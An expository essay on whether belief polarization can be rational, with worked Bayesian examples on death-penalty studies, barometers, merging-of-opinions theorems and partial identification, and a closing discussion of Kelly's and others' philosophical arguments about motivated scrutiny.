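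Benoît and Dubra prove a general version for people who have all seen the same earlier evidence. Except in borderline cases, new evidence makes everyone above some level of belief in the claim more confident, and everyone below it less confident, if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the earlier evidence. Here "similar" means that both favour the claim more strongly under the same answer to the second unknown.

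A single pair can also polarize in another way. Suppose the second study had found that murder rose in both places. That counts against deterrence whatever the reason for adopting the death penalty, yet Nora's confidence in deterrence would rise from 50.1% to 50.2% while Omar's fell from 47.9% to 47.7%. Murder rising in both places makes it much more likely that places adopt the death penalty because murder is rising, and Nora has come to associate that explanation with deterrence. But the effect is confined to people in the middle. Everyone above 51% or below 47% would become less confident of deterrence, so the population would not polarize.

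The theory implies that experts, who have usually read the same literature, may be especially prone to polarize. Benoît and Dubra give the example of the business cycle, during which wages change little while employment changes a lot. Some economists conclude that prices are slow to adjust and markets work badly. Others conclude that markets work well and that people are very willing to work more or less when wages change slightly. Another cycle of the same kind will tend to strengthen both opinions.

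### How linked beliefs produce factions

People also have beliefs about a second unknown, and those beliefs change with the evidence too. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) uses this to explain why people who disagree about one question often come to disagree about several.

The example is a barometer that says the air pressure is low. Everyone agrees that the barometer either works or systematically gives the wrong answer, and that there is a 90% chance of a "low" reading if the pressure is low and it works, or if the pressure is high and it doesn't. In the other two cases the chance is 10%. Consider four people who hold every combination of two opinions about the pressure and two about the barometer:

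| | Pressure is low | Barometer works |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 70% → 76% | 60% → 74% |
| Second person | 70% → 63% | 40% → 56% |
| Third person | 30% → 37% | 60% → 44% |
| Fourth person | 30% → 24% | 40% → 26% |

Before the reading, you couldn't predict someone's opinion of the barometer from their opinion about the pressure. Afterwards, two people lean towards both claims and two lean against both. The reading is strong evidence that the claims are either both true or both false, but it doesn't show which. Anyone who believed one claim and doubted the other has to give up one of those views.

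Freeborn simulated 40 people with random starting beliefs and found that repeated evidence of this kind sorted them into two clusters. Adding two more linked questions, about the type of barometer and whether that type is reliable, produced four clusters. In a political version, evidence about a vaccine might change people's trust in scientists in general, which could then change their beliefs about climate change, until opinions on the two unrelated sciences became correlated.

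Danenberg gives an even simpler case, in which people learn only that the same side is right on two issues. Each issue is the second unknown for the other. One person thinks liberal policy is 62.5% likely to be best on the economy and 62.5% likely to be best on immigration. They assign a probability of 3/8 to liberal policy being best on both, 1/8 to conservative policy being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixtures. When they learn that neither mixture is right, they rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which raises their confidence in liberal policy to 75% on each issue. Someone with the opposite priors who learns the same thing falls from 37.5% to 25% on each issue, so the two people have polarized on both.

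But the first person's probability that conservative policy is best on *both* issues has doubled from 12.5% to 25%. Danenberg proves that two Bayesians' beliefs cannot diverge on every such combination of issues after one piece of public evidence. This extends Baliga and colleagues' theorem to several questions.

Freeborn reaches a related conclusion about people's beliefs as a whole. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. By this measure, the total distance between two people's beliefs equals their distance on what the evidence will be plus the distance they can expect to remain after seeing it. Neither part can be negative, so a person should never expect the total distance to grow. If people still move apart on the separate questions, Freeborn argues, they should expect their answers to become more closely linked. This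 holds only in expectation, so surprising evidence can still leave two people further apart overall.

Whether that is reassuring depends on what people need to agree about. Two people who both now accept that the pressure is low if and only if the barometer works will still disagree about whether to take an umbrella if they disagree about whether the barometer works.

### Scientists who discount their opponents' evidence

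In all the models so far, everyone accepts that the evidence is genuine. In real disputes, people often doubt evidence because of who collected it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses the example of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and prescribe longer ones, while most believe symptoms that linger after treatment have other causes. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each distrusts the other's evidence.

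O'Connor and Weatherall simulate scientists choosing between an established method, which works half the time, and a new one that is slightly better. The scientists know only that the new method is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think it is better keep testing it and share their results with everyone, while the rest stay with the old method and produce no new information. If all the scientists trust each other's results and update by Bayes' rule, they always end up agreeing, usually on the better method.

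The researchers then add mistrust. A scientist who hears a colleague's result E gives it a probability c of being genuine, and updates using a formula called Jeffrey's rule:

new P(H) = P(H|E) × c + P(H|not-E) × (1 − c)

When c is 1, this is the same as Bayes' rule. In the model, c falls as the distance d between the two scientists' beliefs grows:

c = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

The number m sets how quickly trust falls as d grows. Once m × d reaches 1, c equals the probability the scientist already gave to E, so the report has no effect. When m is 2, scientists ignore anyone whose belief differs from their own by 50 percentage points or more.

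Suppose one scientist is 60% confident that the new method is better and another is 30% confident. They agree that it works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The first scientist tries it ten times and it works seven times, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favor of the new method. The first scientist's confidence rises to 88%. By Bayes' rule, the second's should rise to about 68%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 20. But if the second scientist mistrusts the first, the second's confidence rises only to 45%, and the gap grows to 43 points. Because the gap is now wider, the second scientist will discount the next result even more.

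Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulations ended in stable disagreement, 40% in agreement on the better method and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on the settings and a single lasting holdout counted as disagreement. The effect of mistrust is more robust. The faster trust fell with distance between beliefs, the more often groups split and the more scientists ended up with the false belief. Even when m was 1, too low for permanent disagreement, groups typically took two or three times as long to agree as with full trust.

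This is a weaker defence of polarization than the earlier models provide, because the scientists are not full Bayesians. A full Bayesian would treat a colleague's reliability as a second unknown, with its own prior, and would learn about it from the colleague's record. These scientists instead recalculate trust from how far apart their beliefs currently are. The order in which they hear two reports can therefore affect their final beliefs, whereas a full Bayesian would reach the same belief in either order.

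O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that the rule is a reasonable shortcut, not that it is individually rational. Someone who has been badly wrong before is a worse source, and people often have only their own beliefs to judge who has been wrong. They also note that a Bayesian with suitably chosen beliefs about colleagues' honesty would respond to a report as the rule prescribes. But the scientists in the model all report honest data, so their mistrust is misplaced and makes the group do worse.

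### The objection that these models can fit anything

If theorists can choose the second unknown freely, it seems they could make almost any disagreement look rational. Jern and colleagues raise this worry about their own work, and their treatment of the death penalty experiment shows why it is serious. They explain the same results with a second network, in which expert opinion plays no part. Here V is the strength of the deterrent effect, from 1 to 4, and "deters" means a 3 or a 4. One study finds a very weak effect and the other a very strong one. With suitable priors, a supporter's belief that the death penalty deters rises from 80% to 85%, and an opponent's falls from 20% to 15%. Both networks reproduce the main pattern, but nobody had asked the participants what they thought about experts or about the strength of the effect.

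Jern and colleagues say only that such explanations are plausible and that the experiment's results cannot rule them out. That is enough to refute the claim that polarization must be irrational, but it does not establish that the participants were rational. Likewise, describing a network in which a real disagreement would make sense does not establish that the people who disagree are rational.

Some behaviour cannot be justified even with a second unknown. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No prior or table can justify this, because a Bayesian's expected posterior must equal their prior. Alice meets this requirement. Mixed studies make her more confident of deterrence, but two studies against it would lower her confidence from 80% to 54%.

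A particular second unknown can also fail a test, because defending it requires claims about what else people believe. If the network with experts is right, supporters of the death penalty should say, before they read anything, that most experts disagree with them. And if Alice and Bob both learned for certain that the experts accept deterrence, the mixed studies should lower both of their beliefs, to 59% and 8%. If real supporters who learned this still grew more confident after reading the studies, that explanation would be wrong. In their own experiment on medical diagnosis, Jern and colleagues avoided some of the guesswork about what people already believed by giving participants the relevant background information.

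Benoît and Dubra's theory also predicts that a population should not polarize when new evidence depends on a different second unknown from the evidence that formed its opinions. For example, people who formed their views on nuclear deterrence from past false alarms might read conflicting research from psychology and neuroscience on how people handle threats. Some would become more confident and others less, but there is no reason for their reactions to follow their existing opinions. By contrast, if people simply interpret mixed evidence to suit themselves, they should polarize on it whenever they disagree.

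The psychologist Scott Plous came closer than most to measuring a second unknown. He gave people an account of a false alarm that briefly raised American readiness for nuclear war, and asked whether it mattered more that the system had failed or that the safeguards had worked. As Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts, people who chose the safeguards became more confident that deterrence was safe, while those who chose the failure became less confident. Benoît and Dubra cite this result as support, but warn that the experiment was not designed to test their theory. Because the question was about the incident itself, people may also have picked whichever answer suited the opinion they already had. A better test would ask about the second unknown before people read the account, without revealing which answer supported which side.

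Without such a measurement, even a large public split is hard to interpret. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) uses the example of the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony. Between polls taken before and after the hearing, the share of Americans unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, while belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45% and belief in Kavanaugh from 26% to 33%. Afterwards, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Those figures could result from different background beliefs about the witnesses or from party loyalty.

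Freeborn and colleagues suggest that agreement on background assumptions may resolve disputes that more evidence would only entrench. Benoît and Dubra likewise recommend informing people about the second unknown before giving them more evidence on the main question. Doing so would also test whether the second unknown explains the polarization. If opponents came to agree on why places adopt the death penalty, and mixed studies of murder rates still moved their views further apart, something else must be sustaining the dispute.

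## Whether unlimited shared evidence ends disagreement

Alice and Bob moved apart after reading two studies of the death penalty, and Nora and Omar did so after seeing results from four places. More evidence might have led each pair to agree. Many statisticians and philosophers expect priors to "wash out", meaning that people who start far apart will agree once they have shared enough evidence. Nielsen and Stewart quote Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who wrote in 1963 that this merging of opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

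In the simplest case, unlimited shared evidence does end disagreement. Suppose the pair who start at 80% and 20% see 20 results from a test that is right 75% of the time. If the claim is true, there will typically be 15 positives and 5 negatives. The negatives cancel five of the positives, and the remaining ten give a combined likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Both people are now more than 99.99% confident. The first person's odds are still 16 times the second's, so the log-odds gap hasn't changed, but the difference in percentage points is now negligible.

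### The two classical theorems

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a much more general result in 1949. It concerns one person with a prior over possible states of the world, who makes independent observations whose probabilities depend on the state. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the main condition as identifiability, which means that no two states assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. The person's belief then concentrates on the true state as observations accumulate. Roughly, the person can learn the probabilities from the long-run frequencies and use them to identify the state.

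The guarantee has exceptions, but the person's own prior gives them a total probability of zero. Critics object that this makes the theorem too easy to satisfy. Someone who is certain of a single state meets its conditions, but will believe the truth only if that state is the true one. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior leaves very few exceptions. If the list of states is finite, for example, there are no exceptions for anyone who gives every state a nonzero probability. The criticism is stronger when the unknown is something like a curve that could take any shape, because there can then be very many exceptions even for a prior that looks sensible.

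David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of evidence, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their predictions of all future evidence will almost certainly merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition, called *absolute continuity*, as agreement about which events are possible. It allows any amount of disagreement about how probable those events are.

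In an example from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two people watch the same flips of a coin with an unknown bias. One starts as if they had already seen one head and eight tails, and the other as if they had seen eight heads and one tail. They therefore start by giving heads a probability of 11% and 89%, respectively. After n flips, their predictions differ by 7/(n + 9), which is 7 percentage points after 91 flips and about 1 point after 600.

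The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to everything seen so far. This ratio moves whenever one person predicts better than the other. Blackwell and Dubins's condition ensures that it eventually settles at a positive number, which can happen only if the two people's predictions become alike. If 65% of the flips come up heads, the ratio levels off when the second person has given the sequence about 76 times the probability that the first did, and from then on neither predicts noticeably better.

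Doob's theorem is about learning the true state, and it requires evidence that can distinguish between the states. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which is about predicting future evidence, doesn't require this. Two people can therefore come to agree in their predictions of everything they will observe while still disagreeing about which state is the true one.

### When one person rules out what the other allows

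Nielsen and Stewart examine what happens when Blackwell and Dubins's condition partly fails. They assume that the evidence would eventually settle every question, and that anything one person could observe in a finite time is also possible according to the other. They then split the first person's prior into a part with weight δ that satisfies the condition and a part that concentrates on things the second person rules out. The first person must give probability δ to their opinions merging, probability 1 − δ to their ending up as far apart as possible, and no probability to anything in between, such as a gap that settles at 0.6.

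For example, suppose Julia thinks a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and spreads her belief evenly over that range. Ivan does the same with 90% of his belief, but puts the other 10% on the coin being exactly fair. If half of the first 100 flips are heads, Ivan's belief that the coin is exactly fair rises from 10% to 47%, and if half of the first 10,000 are heads, it reaches 90%. Julia's stays at zero, because she started by giving every exact value of the bias a probability of zero. So Ivan should expect a 90% chance that their beliefs will merge and a 10% chance of maximal disagreement, while Julia is certain that they will merge.

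Nielsen and Stewart call this polarization in the limit, although it needn't involve contrary updating. Julia's belief in exact fairness never moves.

They argue convincingly that rationality doesn't require the condition. When the possibilities form a continuous range, people have to give some of them zero probability, and no rule determines which ones. The condition also has little to do with how close two people's opinions are. It can hold when one person gives a claim 99% and the other gives it 1%, but it fails when one gives it a one-in-a-million chance and the other gives it zero. They also point out that "almost certainly" means almost certainly according to the person's own prior. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained that a related theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will.

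Still, Ivan and Julia's lasting disagreement is unusual because it concerns only whether the frequency of heads over an infinite run would be exactly one half. If the coin is fair, both will end up giving heads a chance of very nearly 50% on the next flip, and they will agree closely about the next thousand flips. When a dispute has a short list of possible answers, the condition fails only if someone has given one of those answers a probability of exactly zero, which few people arguing in good faith need to do.

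### When different states produce the same evidence

A more common obstacle is that Doob's condition fails. Economists call a problem *partially identified* if at least one other state gives every possible observation the same probability as the true state does. The true state and all such lookalikes make up the *identified set*. Danenberg derives what a Bayesian will believe after unlimited evidence of this kind:

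limit P(state) = prior P(state) / prior P(identified set)

for any state in the identified set, and zero for the rest. Within the set, the prior never washes out.

Alice and Bob are in this position. In Jern and colleagues' model, a study has a 50% chance of supporting deterrence in two different situations. In one, the death penalty deters crime but most experts think it doesn't, and in the other it doesn't deter crime but most experts think it does. In either situation, about half of all studies will support deterrence and half will oppose it, however many there are. Alice's priors for the two situations were 0.64 and 0.04, so her belief in deterrence approaches 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Bob's approaches 6%. Two studies had moved them only to 88% and 12%, so a thousand more would push them further apart.

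In Benoît and Dubra's example, the share of places where murder rises after they adopt the death penalty is 80%, 72%, 10% or 9%, depending on why places adopt it and whether it works. These four numbers all differ, so by Doob's theorem Nora and Omar, unlike Alice and Bob, would eventually agree. But to reach a typical likelihood ratio of 100, they would need independent results from about 250 places to separate 80% from 72%, and from about 8,000 to separate 10% from 9%. In practice, their disagreement could last as long as Alice and Bob's.

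Partial identification can also polarize people on several questions at once. In Danenberg's example, two people with mirror-image priors polarized on both the economy and immigration when they learned that the same side is right on each. Suppose they instead read a series of studies, each of which reports whether the issues go "together" or "apart" and is right 80% of the time. The table shows their confidence in liberal policy on each issue if every study reports "together".

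| Studies read | First person | Second person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 2 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 47 |
| Unlimited | 75% | 25% | 50 |

The studies rule out a mixture of liberal and conservative policy, but give no evidence about whether "liberal on both" or "conservative on both" is true. The first person initially thought "liberal on both" was three times as likely as "conservative on both", and still does. If the studies had kept reporting "apart", both people would have moved to 50% on each issue and would no longer have disagreed on either.

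Danenberg proves that when there are two yes-or-no issues, only evidence of the first kind can polarize people permanently on both. When the issues have more possible answers, other patterns of evidence can also have this effect, but the evidence must always leave the highest and lowest answers on each issue open, and it must not clearly favour high or low answers overall.

How much divergence is possible depends on which beliefs have to diverge. Danenberg compares three definitions, from the weakest to the strictest:

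| Beliefs must diverge on | After one signal | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each issue separately (coordinatewise order) | Possible | Possible |
| Each issue, and high answers on both at once (upper orthant order) | Possible | Impossible |
| Every combination, including a high answer on at least one issue (stochastic dominance) | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row extends the impossibility theorem for a single question. In an example of the middle row, conservative policy is the "high" answer, and a think tank is certain to publish a report if liberal policy is best on both issues, has a 50% chance of publishing it if conservative policy is best on both, and won't publish it otherwise. A liberal starts with probabilities of 80% for liberal on both, 10% for conservative on both and 5% for each of the two mixed cases. A conservative starts with 10% for liberal on both, 50% for conservative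 on both and 20% for each mixed case. When the report comes out, the liberal's probability for "conservative on both" falls from 10% to 6%, while the conservative's rises from 50% to 71%. They also move apart on each issue, although the conservative rises only from 70% to 71%. But both become less confident that conservative policy is best on *at least one* issue, so they don't meet the strictest definition.

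This kind of divergence cannot last. The report is twice as likely in one of the two remaining situations as in the other, so a long series of such reports would show which is true. In the limit, everyone raises their probability for each state in the identified set and lowers it to zero for all other states. Two people must therefore move in the same direction on "conservative on both", which rules out the middle row.

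Pollsters usually ask about issues one at a time, so the first row is closest to what they measure. If opposed groups drift apart for decades on every issue in a survey, that alone doesn't show anyone is updating badly. Lasting divergence on combinations of issues would be harder to explain, and pollsters could look for it.

### When people are slightly unsure what the evidence means

In the examples so far, everyone knew how probable each observation was in each state. People rarely know this exactly. If inspectors found radioactive residue at one site in a country, that would suggest a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites would suggest one more strongly. But if they found residue everywhere they looked, most people would start to doubt the detectors.

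*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny amount of doubt about how accurate the evidence is can prevent agreement. In a version of its example, Vera thinks there is a one-third chance that a country has a programme, and Tom thinks the chance is two-thirds. Both watch a long series of detector readings. Vera is 99% sure that the detectors are right between 74.5% and 75.5% of the time, and Tom is 99% sure that the figure is between 76.5% and 77.5%. Each also gives about a 1% chance to the possibility that the detectors could have any accuracy at all, in which case the readings are no evidence about the programme. Three-quarters of the readings turn out positive.

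| Readings | Vera's belief in a programme | Tom's belief in a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

After 5,000 readings, Tom can attribute the difference between 75% and the 77% he expected to chance. After 20,000 he can't, so he concludes that he was wrong about the detectors and returns to his prior. Vera sees exactly the frequency she expected. If the readings had matched Tom's expectations instead, their positions would have been reversed. With these priors, a gap of about a third or more remains whatever the long-run frequency is.

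Vera and Tom could both have predicted this. Before the first reading, each was about 99% sure of eventually learning the truth, and equally sure that the other wouldn't. Both now expect 75% of later readings to be positive, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds for them, but they still disagree about the weapons programme.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, similarly, in any model of this kind where people would otherwise agree, a doubt can take a form that leaves both people nearly certain of lasting disagreement, however small the doubt is. They also prove that people can agree closely for a long time first, as Vera and Tom did at 5,000 readings, so agreement at one point doesn't guarantee agreement later.

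How serious this problem is depends on the shape of their uncertainty about accuracy. Vera's and Tom's beliefs about accuracy have sharp edges, which makes Tom react strongly to a small surprise. If their uncertainty followed a bell curve and was small enough, they would still come to agree. A bell curve has thin tails, so Tom would find 75% positive readings far more likely with a programme than without one, even if he had expected 77%. With fat tails, which give large surprises more probability, some disagreement remains. People tend to have fat-tailed uncertainty when they are unsure of their own model as well as the quantity they are estimating.

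The disagreement may be very small, though. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' fat-tailed examples, two people start at 50% on the main question. If they expect accuracies of 60% and 80%, each expects a final gap of about 20 points, but if they expect 75% and 77%, the expected gap is less than a fifth of a point. In smooth cases like this one, people end up far apart on the main question only if they disagree substantially about how the evidence works.

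### When people forget how their beliefs are linked

Loh and Phelan (2017), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, study cases in which the evidence has fewer dimensions than the world that produces it. They describe two economists who see weak growth figures after a government stimulus. One concludes that stimulus doesn't work, and the other that the economy was in worse shape than anyone had thought. Growth depends on both the effect of the stimulus and the state of the economy, so each economist can use the same figures to learn about a different one.

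In the model, the economy and the stimulus each produce a success or a failure every period, and people see only the total number of successes. Suppose the chance of success is 80% for a strong economy or an effective stimulus, and 20% for a weak economy or an ineffective stimulus. The first economist is 60% confident that the economy is strong and 40% confident that the stimulus is effective, and the second economist's figures are the reverse. In fact, either the economy is strong or the stimulus is effective, but not both. The most common total is then one success, which fits a strong economy with an ineffective stimulus exactly as well as a weak economy with an effective one.

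A full Bayesian in the first economist's position would end up 69% confident in the economy and 31% confident in the stimulus, and one in the second economist's position would end up with the reverse. The gap between them on each question would grow from 20 points to 38 and stop there. But Loh and Phelan's economists reach opposite conclusions with complete certainty, because each becomes sure of whichever of the two they found more likely at the start, however slightly.

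They go further because they take a shortcut. After each period they store one probability for the economy and one for the stimulus, but not how the two are connected. A full Bayesian remembers that if the economy is weak, the stimulus must have worked. The first economist forgets this, and so treats the next total of one success as fresh support for a strong economy. The difference is small at first. After two such totals, the shortcut gives 68% for a strong economy and full updating gives 66%.

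Loh and Phelan call their agents boundedly rational, and their model is best read as showing how a reasonable habit goes wrong. If the economy and the stimulus have different success rates, the evidence separates the two explanations, so a full Bayesian would learn the truth, but people using the shortcut might not. For at least 27% of the possible combinations of success rates, some starting beliefs give them a chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer. They always learn the truth when the economy and the stimulus are both good or both bad, because unambiguous totals are then common enough.

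People can rationally disagree more after seeing more data, up to a limit set by their priors. But if more data makes both sides certain of opposite conclusions, and neither had ruled out the other's view beforehand, at least one side's beliefs are probably inconsistent.

### Which further evidence would help

Anyone who proposes to settle a dispute with more research should first ask whether the research will provide evidence about the second unknown itself, or only evidence about the disputed claim whose interpretation depends on that unknown. This applies to evidence about AI as well as to murder rates. One way to check is to list the combinations of answers to both questions that the two sides still consider possible, and see whether the new evidence is more likely under some combinations than others. If it is equally likely under all of them, more of it won't help.

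Another 20,000 readings from the same country would not help Vera and Tom settle their disagreement. Readings from a country that everybody knows has a weapons programme would be much more useful. If three-quarters of those were also positive, Tom would learn that a weapons programme produces positive readings at this rate, and he would have to reinterpret all the readings he had dismissed.

To resolve their disagreement, the two people who have learned that the economy and immigration go together need evidence about either issue on its own. Suppose they read three independent studies of the economy, each with a result four times as likely if liberal policy is best as if it isn't. The first person's confidence in liberal economic policy rises from 75% to more than 99%, and the second's from 25% to 96%. Because the evidence that drove them apart also made them sure that the two issues go together,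 their beliefs about immigration change by the same amounts, and studying one issue nearly settles both.

Alice and Bob could reach agreement by commissioning a survey of experts, without any more studies of the death penalty. If most experts rejected deterrence, an even split among a large number of studies would show that the death penalty deters crime, because if it didn't, only 10% of the studies would have supported deterrence. If most experts accepted deterrence, the same split would show that the death penalty doesn't deter crime, because if it did, 90% of the studies would have supported deterrence.

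## Philosophical arguments over whether polarized beliefs are justified

In almost all the models so far, people update on the evidence they receive, but real people also decide how closely to examine it. Someone who reads two studies of the death penalty may skim the one she agrees with and read the other line by line, and she may then know something about the second study that her opponent doesn't. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that beliefs reached this way can be justified, with one large qualification. Other philosophers have disputed both his claim and the qualification.

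### Dismissing evidence because it must be misleading

Kelly starts with a cruder way to polarize. Suppose Clara believes that the death penalty deters murder. She infers that any evidence against deterrence is misleading, since it points away from the truth. Ignoring misleading evidence seems sensible to her because she wants to believe what is true, so she dismisses the studies against deterrence and counts the ones in favour. Her opponent Hugo reasons in the same way from the opposite belief, and their beliefs move further apart when they see the same mixed evidence. Kelly calls this *Kripkean dogmatism*, after Saul Kripke, who raised the underlying puzzle in a lecture.

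Hardly anyone defends this reasoning, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. If Clara has good evidence for deterrence, she is justified in believing in it. People who are justified in believing something are normally justified in believing what plainly follows from it. So before she reads anything, Clara seems justified in thinking that any evidence she finds against deterrence will be misleading.

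Gilbert Harman, who published the first discussion of the puzzle, answered that Clara's justification can change when she reads an opposing study. She is justified in calling the study misleading only if she is justified in believing in deterrence, and reading the study may take away her justification for that belief. So by the time she has read the study and could dismiss it, she may no longer have grounds to do so.

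Kelly also asks us to suppose that Clara has no opinion yet and that two equally reliable authorities disagree. If she is a dogmatist, she will believe whichever one she consults first and then dismiss the other, even if she chose the first only because that authority's office was closer to home. Kelly thinks this cannot be right. He accepts the *commutativity of evidence*, the principle that what it is reasonable to believe depends on a person's total evidence and not on the order in which it arrived. Many philosophers share this principle, and full Bayesians obey it because likelihood ratios can be multiplied in any order.

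Kelly uses the same principle against a milder view. Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the original death penalty experiment, wrote that people with a well-founded opinion may reasonably give more credence to studies that agree with it. Kelly objects that whichever evidence came first would then reduce the weight given to later evidence.

Both positions are partly right. Suppose 80% of studies are sound and always reach the right conclusion, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. Clara is 90% confident that deterrence works when she reads a study that finds it doesn't. She should think there is a 56% chance that this study is unsound, compared with 12% for a study that supports her view, so she is justified in trusting it less. But a study is still nine times as likely to find against deterrence if deterrence doesn't work as if it does, so her confidence should fall to 50%. The ratio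 of nine already allows for the chance that the study is unsound. If she discounted the study further because she disagreed with it, she would be counting her prior opinion twice.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Kelly doubts that most people who polarize are dogmatists. In the experiments, participants paid more attention to studies that went against their opinions, and the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described their criticisms as "largely appropriate". People are also better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion.

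To show why this matters, Kelly imagines two versions of a conversation in which Socrates argues that human beings have immortal souls, and Cebes, who is sure they don't, remains unconvinced. In the first version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the second, he also suspects a mistake, so he goes through the argument carefully and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses.

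In both versions, Cebes would have accepted the argument if he had started out neutral. But only the first Cebes gives his own opinion as the reason for rejecting it. The second gives the ambiguity, which is just as good a reason as it would be if a believer in immortality had found it. His prior opinion explains how he came to discover the flaw, and has no bearing on whether the flaw is real. (Kelly allows that the first response is occasionally reasonable. Zeno's contemporaries could reject his proofs that motion is impossible without being able to say what was wrong with them.)

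People also search harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose Clara and Hugo learn that a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. Clara accepts deterrence as the explanation and stops there. Hugo looks for another explanation, and perhaps finds that the first state has far more police. If so, the murder rates should raise his confidence in deterrence by less than they raise Clara's.

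Kelly's central claim is that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival hypotheses a person is aware of. His historical example is the argument that living things are so well adapted to their surroundings that God must have designed them. Once Darwin had offered another explanation, the same facts gave less support to design, and Kelly thinks this would have been true even if there had been no reason to prefer Darwin's explanation. This claim goes beyond the Bayesian models in earlier sections, where everyone starts with a complete list of possibilities. Bayes' rule specifies how to redistribute probability over that list, but not what to do when someone thinks of a possibility that wasn't on it.

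It also seems to conflict with the principle about order. If Clara had seen the evidence against deterrence first, she would have become a disbeliever and searched for flaws in the evidence for it. Kelly answers by distinguishing two senses of "evidence". *Narrow evidence* is data, such as crime statistics. *Broad evidence* is everything a person is aware of that affects what they are justified in believing, including the alternative explanations they know about. Clara and Hugo have the same narrow evidence but different broad evidence. The order in which they saw the data affected what broad evidence each ended up with, but anyone with Clara's broad evidence should believe what she does, however they got it.

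Two Bayesians who polarize must disagree about what the evidence means, and Kelly describes one way that people who first interpreted it the same way could come to disagree. His account also suggests a remedy. Clara and Hugo can tell each other about the flaws and explanations they have found, which will make their broad evidence much more alike.

### What people should do once they know

Kelly separates how much time to spend on a piece of evidence from what to believe afterwards. The first is a practical question, and the answer may depend on, for example, whether you have a flight to catch. Scientists put far more work into results their theories can't explain than into results they can, and Kelly doesn't think this is unreasonable.

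Kelly imagines that you are his only source of information about a man named Leopold, and that you tell him everything bad about Leopold and nothing good. If Kelly doesn't know this, it is reasonable for him to think badly of Leopold. Once he finds out, it would be unreasonable not to revise his opinion. Similarly, people who don't know that they look harder at unwelcome evidence can be justified in their polarized beliefs. But anyone who knows about this tendency, including Kelly's readers, should be less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured.

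Suppose half of all studies are flawed. A sound study is right 75% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, and anyone who examines a study carefully enough will learn which kind it is. Clara is 80% confident of deterrence after hearing about one study on each side. She then examines only the study against it.

| | Finds a flaw | Finds no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Clara takes the study she didn't examine to be sound | 92% | 80% |
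| Clara allows for the chance that it is flawed too | 87% | 69% |

In the first row, Clara's confidence can rise but never fall, so a long series of such searches would push it steadily upwards. In the second row, her confidence can still rise, but it falls if the opposing study holds up. The chance of finding a flaw is 61%, so on average she stays at 80%. Hugo starts at 20% and examines only the study for deterrence, and his figures mirror hers. If both find flaws and allow for the study they didn't examine, they move to 87% and 13%. If they then compare notes, they return to 80% and 20%.

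On Kelly's advice, forecasters who know about this tendency should become less confident in their long-held views. Someone who has long thought an AI catastrophe likely should lower their estimate, and someone who has long thought it very unlikely should raise theirs. Kelly doesn't say by how much, and his argument doesn't require either of them to end up near 50%. He thinks the case for a correction is stronger when a person now judges that their original reasons were weak, and he exempts only people with a special reason to think they don't respond to counterevidence in the usual way. Examining the arguments for their own view as closely as those against it would be better still, since the correction is only a substitute for doing that. Forecasters who have already exchanged detailed criticisms with the other side have less to correct.

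### Flaws that people could have found

McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, accepts Kelly's account of how people polarize but denies that their beliefs are justified. Both start from *evidentialism*, the view that what a person is justified in believing depends entirely on their evidence, but they disagree about what it takes to have evidence. McWilliams counts *motivated defeaters* as part of a person's evidence. These are flaws the person could find just by thinking more about the evidence in front of them, and misses only because they aren't motivated to. If the study Clara likes has such a flaw, the flaw is part of her evidence even if she hasn't noticed it, and she isn't justified in growing more confident.

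McWilliams also compares someone like Clara with a person who hears only her conclusion and trusts her. Intuitively, only the listener is justified in believing it. Motivated defeaters would explain the difference, because Clara has the flawed study and the listener does not.

Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous* (2024), replies that this standard is too strict. People might find almost any flaw if they were motivated enough, so the standard would mean that nobody who had overlooked a flaw was justified, however subtle it was. Westfall would instead require some minimum level of scrutiny, and borrows two cases from the philosopher Errol Lord to show roughly where it might lie. In one, Lord's wife tells him that she can't pick up their son, but he is reading a magazine and doesn't take it in. In the other, a slip of paper inside a book on his shelf records that he ate pizza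 on a certain day in 2004. Lord was in a position to know the first fact but not the second. Westfall thinks people are likewise in a position to notice only some of the flaws they overlook, but admits to having no exact test for which ones.

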